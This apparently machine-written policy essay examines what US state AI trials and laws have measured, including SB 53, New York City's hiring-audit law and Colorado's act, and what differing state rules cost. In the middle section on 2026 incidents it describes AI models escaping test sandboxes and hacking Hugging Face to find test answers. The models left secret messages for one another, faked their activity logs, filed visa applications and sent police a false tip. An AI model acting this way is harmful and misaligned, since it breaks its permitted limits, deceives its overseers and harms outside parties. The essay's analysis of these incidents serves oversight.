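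Results from office assistants are also weak evidence about riskier uses of AI in government. Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, examined 30 cases and found that state systems often combine help for the public with control over who gets a benefit, especially in welfare and public health. The study describes how governments use these systems but does not measure their effects. A chatbot that drafts a poor email wastes a few minutes of an employee's time, while a program that wrongly flags a benefit claim as fraud can leave a family unable to pay its rent. The child-protection trial in Northampton County, which randomly gave supervisors access to a risk score, shows that governments can properly test even systems this sensitive.

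### Driverless cars

Driverless cars come closest to meeting the conditions that made school reforms easy to compare. States set their own terms for testing and operating them, but since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, has required companies to report crashes wherever they happen. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of AI Is in the States*, use these cars as their main example of states adopting different AI policies, and propose that researchers use the differences to study the policies' effects.

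Common reporting makes such a study possible because crashes in Arizona and California are counted the same way. If each state wrote its own definition, a state that counted every scraped bumper would look more dangerous than one that counted only injuries. Researchers still need the cars' mileage, which crash reports alone don't provide. If one state records 30 crashes in 10 million miles and another records 20 in 4 million, the second has fewer crashes but a higher rate, at 5 per million miles against 3 in the first.

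Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, analysed more than 270 million of its own driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This is far more data than any other state-level AI trial has produced, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

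The result depends on Waymo's estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on the same roads, which is hard to make because people don't report many minor crashes to the police. It also provides little evidence about deaths. The US has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect human drivers to have about three in 270 million miles. That is too few to distinguish a car that halves the risk of death from one that leaves it unchanged.

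The analysis also does not show which state's rules work best. Waymo uses much the same driving software everywhere, so a difference in its crash rates between Phoenix and San Francisco would probably reflect streets and traffic. Companies can also choose to start in states whose rules suit them, as Mallinson and colleagues point out, which makes simple comparisons of states even less reliable.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. Cars with an excellent record on injury crashes can therefore still have a serious fault, and federal crash reports could not have revealed this one because there was no crash to report. A system that also collected reports of dangerous near misses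 would have been more useful to other states.

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide because of what happened in California, though its cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The pause protected people in other states, but it also removed the comparison group, since Waymo's cars no longer used freeways in any state without the ban. A rule about one state's roads can have large effects in other states when a company runs the same software everywhere.

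### How often does a trial lead to a decision?

A state trial is most useful when it has a comparison group, a published result, and a decision based on that result. None of the three best-documented state cases above had all three.

| Trial | Comparison group | Published result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic in Utah | None for patients' health | How often doctors agreed with the AI | New safeguards, proposed after experts objected |
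| ChatGPT in Pennsylvania | None | Employees' estimates of time saved | The state gave AI tools to more employees |
| Waymo in California | Estimated human crash rates | 82% fewer injury crashes, across all its cities | A freeway ban, after incidents without a crash |

Pennsylvania's decision followed from its result, but the result could not show that the tool saved time. California had the best numbers, but it was right to base its decision on something those numbers did not measure.

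There may be good trials elsewhere, but states often cannot say, because they don't know what AI they are using. California's legislature ordered an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. Officials compiled it by emailing agencies twice, and the technology department reported that there were no such systems. Siegel Singh (2026), in *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons*, easily found examples in public sources. Some of them, such as a tool that helps tax staff write replies, may not be high-risk. But the state's unemployment office uses an algorithm that scores applications for likely fraud, and it is hard to justify leaving that off the list.

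*States Should Move AI Pilot Programs from Siloed Tests to Statewide Deployment* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that promotes technology, reports that about 90% of state technology offices have launched AI pilots, but that many struggle to track outcomes or expand beyond a single agency. It recommends that states set clear measures, create central teams to run tests, and then deploy what works. North Carolina, one of the five states it praises, tests tools in 60-day cycles.

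ITIF is right about the measures. Its complaint that pilots go no further is less convincing, because a pilot that ends because the tool didn't help has still been useful. Sixty days is long enough to learn whether staff can use a program and whether it leaks data, but usually too short to show whether it improves service to the public. ITIF describes how the five states organise their trials but gives no measured results from any of them. It praises Utah for basing future regulation on real performance data, but the main data from Doctronic's pilot were the opinions of the company's own doctors.

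Deploying an AI tool statewide would also leave no one in the state to serve as a comparison group. After the teacher evaluation reforms had spread to 44 states, it took years to determine their national effects. A state eager to expand an AI tool can learn its effects sooner by introducing it in some offices or schools before others, in random order.

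## What have state AI laws revealed about AI risks?

State AI laws have so far revealed very little about AI risks. In 2026 AI models broke out of company tests and entered other organisations' computer systems. The public learned of this from the companies, a victim and reporters. A California official said the best-known case fell below the threshold of the state's reporting law. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but few employers have published one. Colorado cut back its AI discrimination law before it had produced any data.

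A state law can make a company publish its plans, report accidents to an agency or pay an outsider to check its work, even when nobody can measure the law's effect. Laws on how companies develop AI leave researchers no comparison group, so the information companies have to provide is most of what a state can hope to learn from them. How much the state learns depends on which events the law covers and on who can read and check the reports.

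### What the frontier laws make companies disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is meant to generate evidence for later laws, so it is fair to judge it by the information it produces. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the dilemma this evidence is meant to ease. AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. Brookings similarly describes the idea behind SB 53 as building the information that future AI policy will need.

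The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, developers must also publish a report on its intended uses, its restrictions and their assessment of its risks.

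The rest of the information goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and stays confidential. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident could soon kill or badly hurt someone, the developer has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model, according to the law as published on Counsel Stack. Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal as developers, which is described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

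New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take much the same approach. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 2025 | December 2025 | 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
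| Outside audit | Optional, but the company must say whether it had one | Optional, as in California | Required every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted their laws, as AEI confirms, but only California's has a record to judge. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the first Illinois audits are still to come. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the Illinois auditors will review whether developers comply with their own policies, which could produce evidence that the other two laws cannot. The California and New York bills also included outside audits, but lawmakers removed them before the final versions.

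### What the first year produced

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first large developer to say how it would comply with California's AI safety law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the plan, published on 19 December 2025, covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system.

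Published frameworks soon let outsiders compare a company's conduct with promises that had legal force. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its model GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI's framework promised that models with a high cybersecurity risk would have special safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the model had reached that risk level but the safeguards appeared to be missing. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

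The law gives outsiders much less help in settling such a dispute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions", but that managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance.

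Companies also write their own obligations under SB 53, which sets no particular standards for what a framework must contain, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If the state enforces whatever a company promises, the company has a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 may not be the cause, since competition between the companies would push them the same way. Whatever the cause, the public would learn less from vaguer frameworks.

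Nobody outside California's government knows how many incident reports the state has received. The reports are exempt from the public records law, and the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature but do not have to. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly committee responsible for the subject, said at a hearing on 10 August, seven months after SB 53 took effect, that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with" the law. Legislators in other states, such as Ohio, could not have known either.

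From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly public report with anonymised incident totals. If the first total is zero, readers won't know whether no serious incidents happened, companies failed to report them, or the definition excluded them. Few companies train models this large, so officials may also have to omit most of the useful detail to keep the reports anonymous.

### How the 2026 incidents became public

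SB 53 faced an unplanned test in the summer of 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models, one of them unreleased, had carried out the attack.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only route to the internet was through one internal service. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

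Other companies then looked for similar cases. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing (Associated Press report, carried by ABC7 San Francisco as *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). By September it had disclosed four such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

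More reports followed in October. In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August, none of which the department had processed. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder.

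| Incident | How it became public |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models hack Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI then identified the attacker |
| Anthropic's models enter outside systems during tests | Anthropic disclosed it |
| Meta's models enter outside systems | Meta disclosed it |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German website in May | Reuters reported it in September |
| An Anthropic model submits visa applications | Anthropic told the State Department, and officials told Axios |
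| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | Philadelphia police announced it |

None of these became public through a state AI law. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta break-ins or the German case either. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the summer's breakouts triggered the law.

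### Why the law did not apply

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four require actual harm, from bodily injury to catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, so those three do not apply.

The fourth category needs no injury, but an incident must pass several tests to fall within it:

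- the model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
- it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour;
- the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the Hugging Face hack might meet the first test and arguably met the second. They thought the third would be the hardest to meet, because the financial damage was small and the hack fell far short of a mass disaster.

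KQED reads the second test differently, saying the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording favours Arnold and Llerena's reading, because the evaluation measured hacking on set tasks and was not designed to make the models deceive OpenAI. A broad reading of the exclusion would also remove most early warnings, since companies usually find dangerous behaviour during testing.

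The evidence on deception changed after the state gave its view. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on an investigation that OpenAI had let them carry out. They found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving a developer than anything known in July. Snow's statement came more than two weeks before the report, so the published record doesn't show whether the state would reach the same view now.

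The order of events illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main criticism. A company must know whether a model was deceptive, and how much the risk has grown, before it knows whether it has to report, but reports are meant to help officials find that out. The company also judges its own case first, and has an interest in the answer. Under this definition, Anthropic's four incidents would probably fail the first test, because Anthropic itself found that the models had hidden nothing.

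The Office of Emergency Services replies that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. If the office received reports of every minor failure, it might well miss the serious ones, but the hack of Hugging Face was not minor, and a report takes a few sentences. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a light report for a wide range of events and keeping narrow definitions for more burdensome duties.

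### Did the state learn anything that companies did not volunteer?

No public information about AI risks has come from a state report. California may have received confidential information, especially in the summaries of internal risk that large developers send, but its officials have not pointed to any. In November, the governor's office called for a stronger law and cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their tests, but companies and journalists had already made such incidents public.

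Shorter reporting deadlines would not have solved this, because they run from when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic found its visa applications in late September, about four months after the first one, and contacted the State Department on 8 October. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought that contact forward by less than two weeks. A reporting deadline would not shorten the longer delay before discovery unless the law also required companies to monitor their models.

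Voluntary disclosure also has serious gaps. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. OpenAI staff gave further details at a security conference in August, including how the models had collaborated without human involvement (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic's October report confirmed several incidents but did not name the systems affected. KQED noted in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had nothing to disclose, and Meta's disclosure soon afterwards supported this.

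A government with its own testers can find things that companies have not reported. British government testers reported an incident involving Anthropic's models that was not among the company's four. California has no such testers, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face hack and can demand evidence that volunteers cannot. He could still uncover facts that the reporting law missed, but only about a case that is already public.

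The federal government had no mandatory disclosure scheme either until October, when a White House task force responded to the visa applications by telling all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately. In its statement, the task force called this "not optional" but named no penalty, according to Curi and colleagues. Federal officials had also learned of the incident from the company.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face hack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Nobody can test Wiener's claim, but an auditor with access to OpenAI's records would have had some chance of seeing the irregular activity in May. Wiener was also running for Congress on the issue, which is a reason for some caution about his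 certainty.

CSIS is more optimistic about these bills and calls the states laboratories of democracy, because the heaviest proposals failed and the modest ones became law. That shows which bills could pass. But SB 1047 never took effect, so its failure is not evidence that audits or shutdown rules would have worked badly, and the summer's events gave some reason to think they would have worked well.

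California has responded quickly. In September it enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) says Connecticut and Virginia also have such a system, although according to the Future of Privacy Forum, Virginia's law only orders a study of one. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) then recommended widening incident reporting and making independent testing compulsory, changes that have not yet been adopted. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also wants SB 53 strengthened.

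California is therefore revising SB 53 before the first yearly totals have appeared. It learned what was wrong with the law from an incident the law did not cover. The state learned quickly by the standards of the school reforms, but more from Hugging Face's security staff and OpenAI's announcement than from its own disclosure system.

### Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Hiring should be much easier to study. Employers use software to score thousands of applicants, and anyone with the records can compare how it treats men and women. New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to make those comparisons public. Although it is a city law, it has been in force longer than the frontier laws, and researchers have checked whether employers obey it.

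Since July 2023 the city has enforced the rule against employers that use an automated tool to make or substantially assist a hiring or promotion decision. These employers must have the tool independently audited for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 10% of men and 8% of women, the ratio for women is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. The law requires employers to calculate the ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. It does not require them to stop using a tool with a low ratio, so its only pressure on them comes from publication.

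For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13, fewer than 5% in either case.

The low number does not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may use no such tool. Others may use one and conclude that it falls outside the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its score counts for more than any other factor or replaces or overrides human judgement. An employer can say that a recruiter always makes the final choice. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell which explanation applies, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit, since a low ratio might help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

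*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, suggests that some of the missing reports did reflect violations. The city department responsible for enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in the two years to June 2025. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected 75% of them. Applicants normally learn about a tool from the employer's notice, so they are unlikely to complain if the employer doesn't post one.

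Even full compliance would have answered only part of the question. An impact ratio of 0.8 for women shows that a tool selects them less often than men, but not whether the applicants differed in experience or how human recruiters would have compared. Employers can also sometimes use an audit based on other employers' data, so the published ratio may not describe their own hiring. Still, hundreds of published ratios would have shown which tools produced large gaps and given researchers a starting point. The city got 18 reports in that sample because it let employers decide whether the rule applied to them and then barely checked.

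### Colorado's law never produced data

Colorado's 2024 act was a more ambitious attempt to collect the same kind of information. It covered AI systems that play a large part in important decisions about people, including jobs, loans, housing and health care. Businesses using them would have had to assess each system's effects every year and tell the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering that one had discriminated. Developers would have had to warn the attorney general and their customers about known risks.

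The attorney general would then have received reports of discrimination from several industries, which New York City's law never provided. These reports would have had the same weakness as SB 53's, since a business that did not look for discrimination would have had none to report, though the yearly assessments were meant to make businesses look.

Colorado's AI act never took effect in its original form. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, opponents challenged it in court, and legislators then scaled it back. By then, governors in other states had vetoed or derailed other wide-ranging AI bills as too onerous, according to ABC News. Because the original act never took effect, nobody has measured its costs or benefits. Critics may be right that it would have cost businesses too much for what it achieved.

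### Which risks can a state measure?

A state could use a rule to measure hiring bias well. Suppose one employer's tool screens 2,000 men and 2,000 women and passes 200 of the men and 160 of the women. If the two groups were equally qualified and the tool treated them alike, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. One employer can therefore detect in a single hiring season that women pass at 0.8 times the rate of men, whereas ten states would need about nine years to detect a 20% cut in the rare dosing injuries described earlier. The harm also falls on identifiable people in one place, and the employer's records link it to the tool.

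At the other extreme, catastrophes are too rare for one year's count to be informative. If catastrophic incidents happened at random at an average rate of three a year, there would be a 5% chance of a year with none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). So if every company obeys SB 53 and California records no catastrophic incident in a year, officials can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three a year, and nobody believes the rate is that high. They would have to wait decades to learn anything useful from the count.

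| Harm | How often it happens | Possible comparison | What a state could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software selects fewer women | Thousands of decisions a year at one large employer | Employers in other states | Whether an audit rule narrows the gap |
| Fraud software wrongly stops a benefit | Possibly many times a month | Other states' agencies, or offices without the software | How often it is wrong, and whether human review helps |
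| A model breaks out of a test | Dozens of known cases in 2026 | None, because the companies serve every state | How common it is, and how it happens |
| A model causes more than 50 deaths | No known case | None | Almost nothing from counting |

Breakouts from tests are the most interesting case, because they are common enough to count and may be a sign of worse to come. But a state would struggle to tell whether its law had reduced them, because New York and California would be counting the same incidents. The total would also rise if companies searched their records more carefully, as Anthropic did in September. A full count would still be valuable to officials everywhere, and California's law could have started one in January if it had not limited reporting to incidents involving an injury or a proven deception.

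States have also left some of the most measurable harms out of their laws. CalMatters reported that SB 53 doesn't apply to government systems that score people and can lead an agency to deny them services or accuse them of fraud. These systems make many decisions about a state's own residents, the agency holds the records, and appeals often reveal wrong decisions. A state that wants to learn about AI risks could start with these systems without asking any company's permission.

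## Do differing state rules cost more than they teach?

Nobody has measured what differing state AI rules cost, and states have so far learned little from them. The published cost figures are forecasts, mostly from groups that want lighter rules or a single national law. Most of these forecasts also estimate the burden of strict rules, which a strict national law would impose too, rather than the extra burden of rules that vary by state.

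Whether differing state rules are worth the burden depends on what they regulate. If Ohio regulates how landlords use AI, software companies may have extra paperwork, but researchers can compare Ohio with Indiana. If California regulates how companies train AI models, people in every state use the resulting models, so researchers have no unaffected state to compare with California. Since December 2025 the federal government has pressed states to drop some of their AI laws, partly by threatening to withhold broadband money.

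### How a patchwork could do harm

Suppose a five-person firm sells tenant-screening software, which 20 states regulate. For each state, someone has to read the law, decide whether it covers the product and write the required documents. In this invented example, the first state takes 120 hours. If the other 19 have copied its law closely, each might take another 10 hours, for a total of 310 hours, or about $17,000 at $56 an hour. If every law has its own definitions and forms, the total is 2,400 hours, or about $134,000. The same amount might be a negligible expense for a company with 10,000 employees.

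Frazier adds two harms that would be harder to see. Laws written early in a technology's life can protect the largest companies, which can comply most easily, and those companies have less reason to develop products that would disrupt their own business. Nobody can count the firms that never started because of a rule, so a low measured cost would not prove that the rule did little harm.

Rules on training raise a harder problem. The Regulatory Review's *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze*, also by Frazier, cites a warning from Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, that even two different training standards would make compliance impossible, because a company cannot afford to train a leading model twice. It would have to obey one state and leave the other. If it obeyed California, people in Ohio would live under a rule that none of their elected representatives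 had voted for, and they would share the harm if the rule was a mistake. Brandeis thought state experiments spared other states that risk.

### Where the cost figures come from

Several studies estimate the cost of state laws. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado think tank unrelated to the campaign group Common Sense Media, modelled Colorado's 2024 act on AI discrimination. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, extended its method to the whole country. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates the value of overriding state AI laws, and ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* estimates the cost of state privacy laws, which are an older kind of law. California commissioned economists to estimate the cost of its own rules, and Rinehart (2025) checked their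 work for the American Enterprise Institute in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*

| Estimate | Headline figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Institute | 40,000 fewer jobs in Colorado in 2030 | An assumed 1% rise in costs in six industries |
| Crenshaw and Richards | Up to 713,000 fewer jobs nationally by 2030 | An assumed 1% fall in productivity if Colorado's rules applied everywhere |
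| CCIA | $600 billion gain for the federal budget over ten years | A forecast of AI's whole economic benefit, credited to overriding state laws |
| ITIF | Over $1 trillion in ten years | An index of privacy rules, set against industry profits, if all 50 states pass different laws |
| California's economists | $835 million in the first year for rules on automated decisions | Hours of work, multiplied by wages and the number of firms |

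The Common Sense Institute chose its 1% to show the effect of even a small cost, and did not calculate it from the act's requirements. For companies that develop AI, it used a study that found the average venture capital deal raised about 40% less money after the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. Applying that drop to venture capital in Colorado gives 764 fewer jobs in 2030. Applying it to the growth of the state's whole technology sector gives 30,359 fewer, and the institute put this larger number in its key findings. Nobody can check either figure, because the act never took effect in its original form.

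Crenshaw and Richards write that the institute "projects" a 1% decline in productivity, but its report describes 1% as an assumption about costs. Their national figures are also for one strict law applied nationwide, not a patchwork of state laws. If the figures are right, they are an argument against Colorado's rules, and a federal law with the same content would do the same damage.

CCIA starts from a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI will raise national income by 1.5% by 2035. It then compares income without AI's contribution to income "with federal preemption", which attributes the entire benefit of AI to Congress overriding state laws. But Penn Wharton published its forecast in September 2025, when Congress had not overridden those laws. Extra tax on the added income accounts for $561 billion of CCIA's $600 billion. If overriding state laws produced only a tenth of AI's benefit,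 the $561 billion would fall to $56 billion.

ITIF comes closest to the right question because it separates the in-state cost of a state's privacy law from the cost to other states. It estimates that California's law costs $78 billion a year, of which other states bear $32 billion. But its $1 trillion total assumes that all 50 states write their own laws. By January 2026, only 20 states had comprehensive privacy laws, and most had followed Virginia's approach, according to Crenshaw (2026). California and Maryland were stricter. ITIF's model also assumes that a state's effect on firms elsewhere grows with its share of the industries that rely on consumer data, so part of the estimated spillover follows from that assumption.

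California's method is the easiest to check. Its economists estimated that a risk assessment would take each firm 120 hours, which costs $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40, and that rules on automated decisions would take programmers 240 to 360 hours. They then averaged three scenarios, in which the rules covered 25%, 50% or 100% of the 52,326 firms subject to the state's privacy law. Rinehart objects that the estimate for a rule meant for every firm should cover every firm. He also thinks the hours are too low. When he asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, two gave estimates of 400 to 580 hours for the risk assessment, and the third gave 90 to 250.

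A chatbot's guess is not evidence of what firms spend, and Rinehart calls all these estimates "heroic". California could measure the spending by asking a random sample of firms to record the hours they spend on compliance.

### What small firms pay

Crenshaw and Richards report that California's new privacy, security and algorithm rules will cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year, and worry that a coffee shop owner will hesitate to use AI. But a coffee shop is unlikely to fall under these rules. When ITIF described California's privacy law, the law covered firms with more than $25 million in revenue, firms that traded in the personal data of more than 50,000 Californians, and firms that earned over half their revenue from selling such data.

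In the Chamber's survey, 65% of small businesses were concerned about the costs of conflicting state and local rules, and a third said they would use less AI if they had to comply with laws like Colorado's and California's. These answers show that firms are worried, but the firms were predicting how they would react to laws that most of them had never had to follow.

The App Association (2025), a trade group for software developers, cites an EU-funded study that found compliance makes up 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That is a heavy burden for a startup. But the study concerns a single set of rules for the whole European market, so it is evidence about the cost of strict regulation, not of differing rules. The association's representative told S&P Global that the full economic impact of the state patchwork "remains uncertain".

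Laws can also affect small firms that they do not cover. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025) points out that startups build their products on the largest companies' models, so a rule that delays or changes those models affects startups too. Engine expected California's SB 53 to add cost and uncertainty, but much less than the vetoed SB 1047 would have.

None of the estimates includes the cost of rules that keep changing. In May 2026, weeks before its act was due to take effect, Colorado replaced it with a lighter disclosure law. Firms that had prepared early wasted part of their work. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). States should revise their experiments, but doing so will keep imposing this cost.

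### Do any state AI laws actually conflict?

Two laws strictly conflict if a company cannot obey both. Neither CCIA nor the Chamber names two state AI laws that do. CCIA describes possible outcomes, such as a contractor having to certify one model for California and another for New York.

Age checks come closer to a conflict between state rules. New York's October law requires at least one age check that does not rely on government identification, and an obvious choice is software that estimates age from a photograph of the face. But Illinois requires written consent before a company collects biometric data, which may include a face scan, and imposes serious penalties. Texas also restricts companies from collecting biometric data to train commercial AI, as Hayden notes. A company that keeps the photographs to prove it checked ages, or to improve its software, therefore takes a legal risk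 that it would avoid by deleting them.

The company can still obey all three states. It can ask for written consent everywhere, delete the photographs, or use another method in Illinois. These choices cost money and may produce worse age checks, so the rules are in tension, but they don't make compliance impossible in the way Lieu described.

The frontier laws are easier to reconcile because their requirements add to one another without conflicting. A company that reports every serious incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's longer deadline, and an audit done for Illinois breaks no rule elsewhere.

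Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (September 2025) that the feared chaos from differing state laws "has not materialized". Many of the AI laws that states passed in 2024 regulated very little. Sixteen states set up bodies to study AI and 15 created research programmes, while 22 banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. States have since passed three laws on frontier AI and many on chatbots, so companies have more to comply with, but nobody has yet identified two laws that a company cannot satisfy at the same time.

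### Has regulation driven investment away?

Government Technology's *Billionaire Tax Threat Hasn’t Stifled Venture Capital Investment* (2026) reports that California companies had raised $366 billion in venture capital so far that year, compared with $27 billion in second-place New York. Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for half of California's total, but even without them the state would have raised nearly seven times as much as New York. California also has some of the country's strictest AI laws.

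This is good evidence against the claim that state AI laws have driven investors out of California, but weak evidence of what the laws cost. A company that wants customers in California generally has to follow California's rules wherever it is based, so moving to Texas would not free it from them. If the rules discouraged investment, the loss would be spread across the country and would not show up in a comparison of states.

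The evidence that AI laws encourage people to use AI is no better. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Laws and AI Adoption* (2025) found that people in states with AI laws searched more for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The correlations were between 0.42 and 0.46, so the laws could account for only about a fifth of the differences in searches between states. Even that share may have another cause, because people in places with many technology workers are probably more likely both to search for AI tools and to elect legislators who write AI laws. Researchers could easily improve on this by checking whether searches grew faster in a state after it passed a law than elsewhere.

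### Pigs, models and state borders

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against trade with other states or burden it too heavily, a limit called the dormant Commerce Clause. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers relied on it to challenge a California law against selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens. Most of the affected farms were in other states, but the Supreme Court let the law stand.

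Frazier thinks the pork decision does not apply to AI, because farmers could keep a separate herd for California but a developer cannot do a separate training run for each state. He concludes that a state rule on training imposes that state's law on all the others, and that courts should not treat such a rule like the pork law.

He may be reading too much into the case. The Court also refused to strike down a state law simply because it has practical effects in other states, so a state rule on AI training would not automatically fail. A court could still find that the rule places an excessive burden on interstate trade.

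Frazier's point about training is technically sound, but companies can also change a model's behaviour after training. They can add a filter, a notice or an age check for users in one state without changing the model itself. How far a state law reaches therefore depends on what it requires companies to do.

| Duty | Can a company meet it in one state only? | Who remains for comparison |
|---|---|---|
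| Audit hiring software for bias | Yes, because the employer knows where the job is | Employers in other states |
| Remind chatbot users that it is a machine | Yes, if the company sorts users by location | Users in other states |
| Keep a model off the market | Yes for an online service, no for a model people can download | States where it is still on sale |
| Report incidents to a state office | Yes, but the same models cause incidents everywhere | Nobody |
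| Publish a safety plan | No, because anyone can read it | Nobody |
| Let an auditor check how a model was tested | No, because every state uses the same model | Nobody |
| Change the training data or method | No | Nobody |

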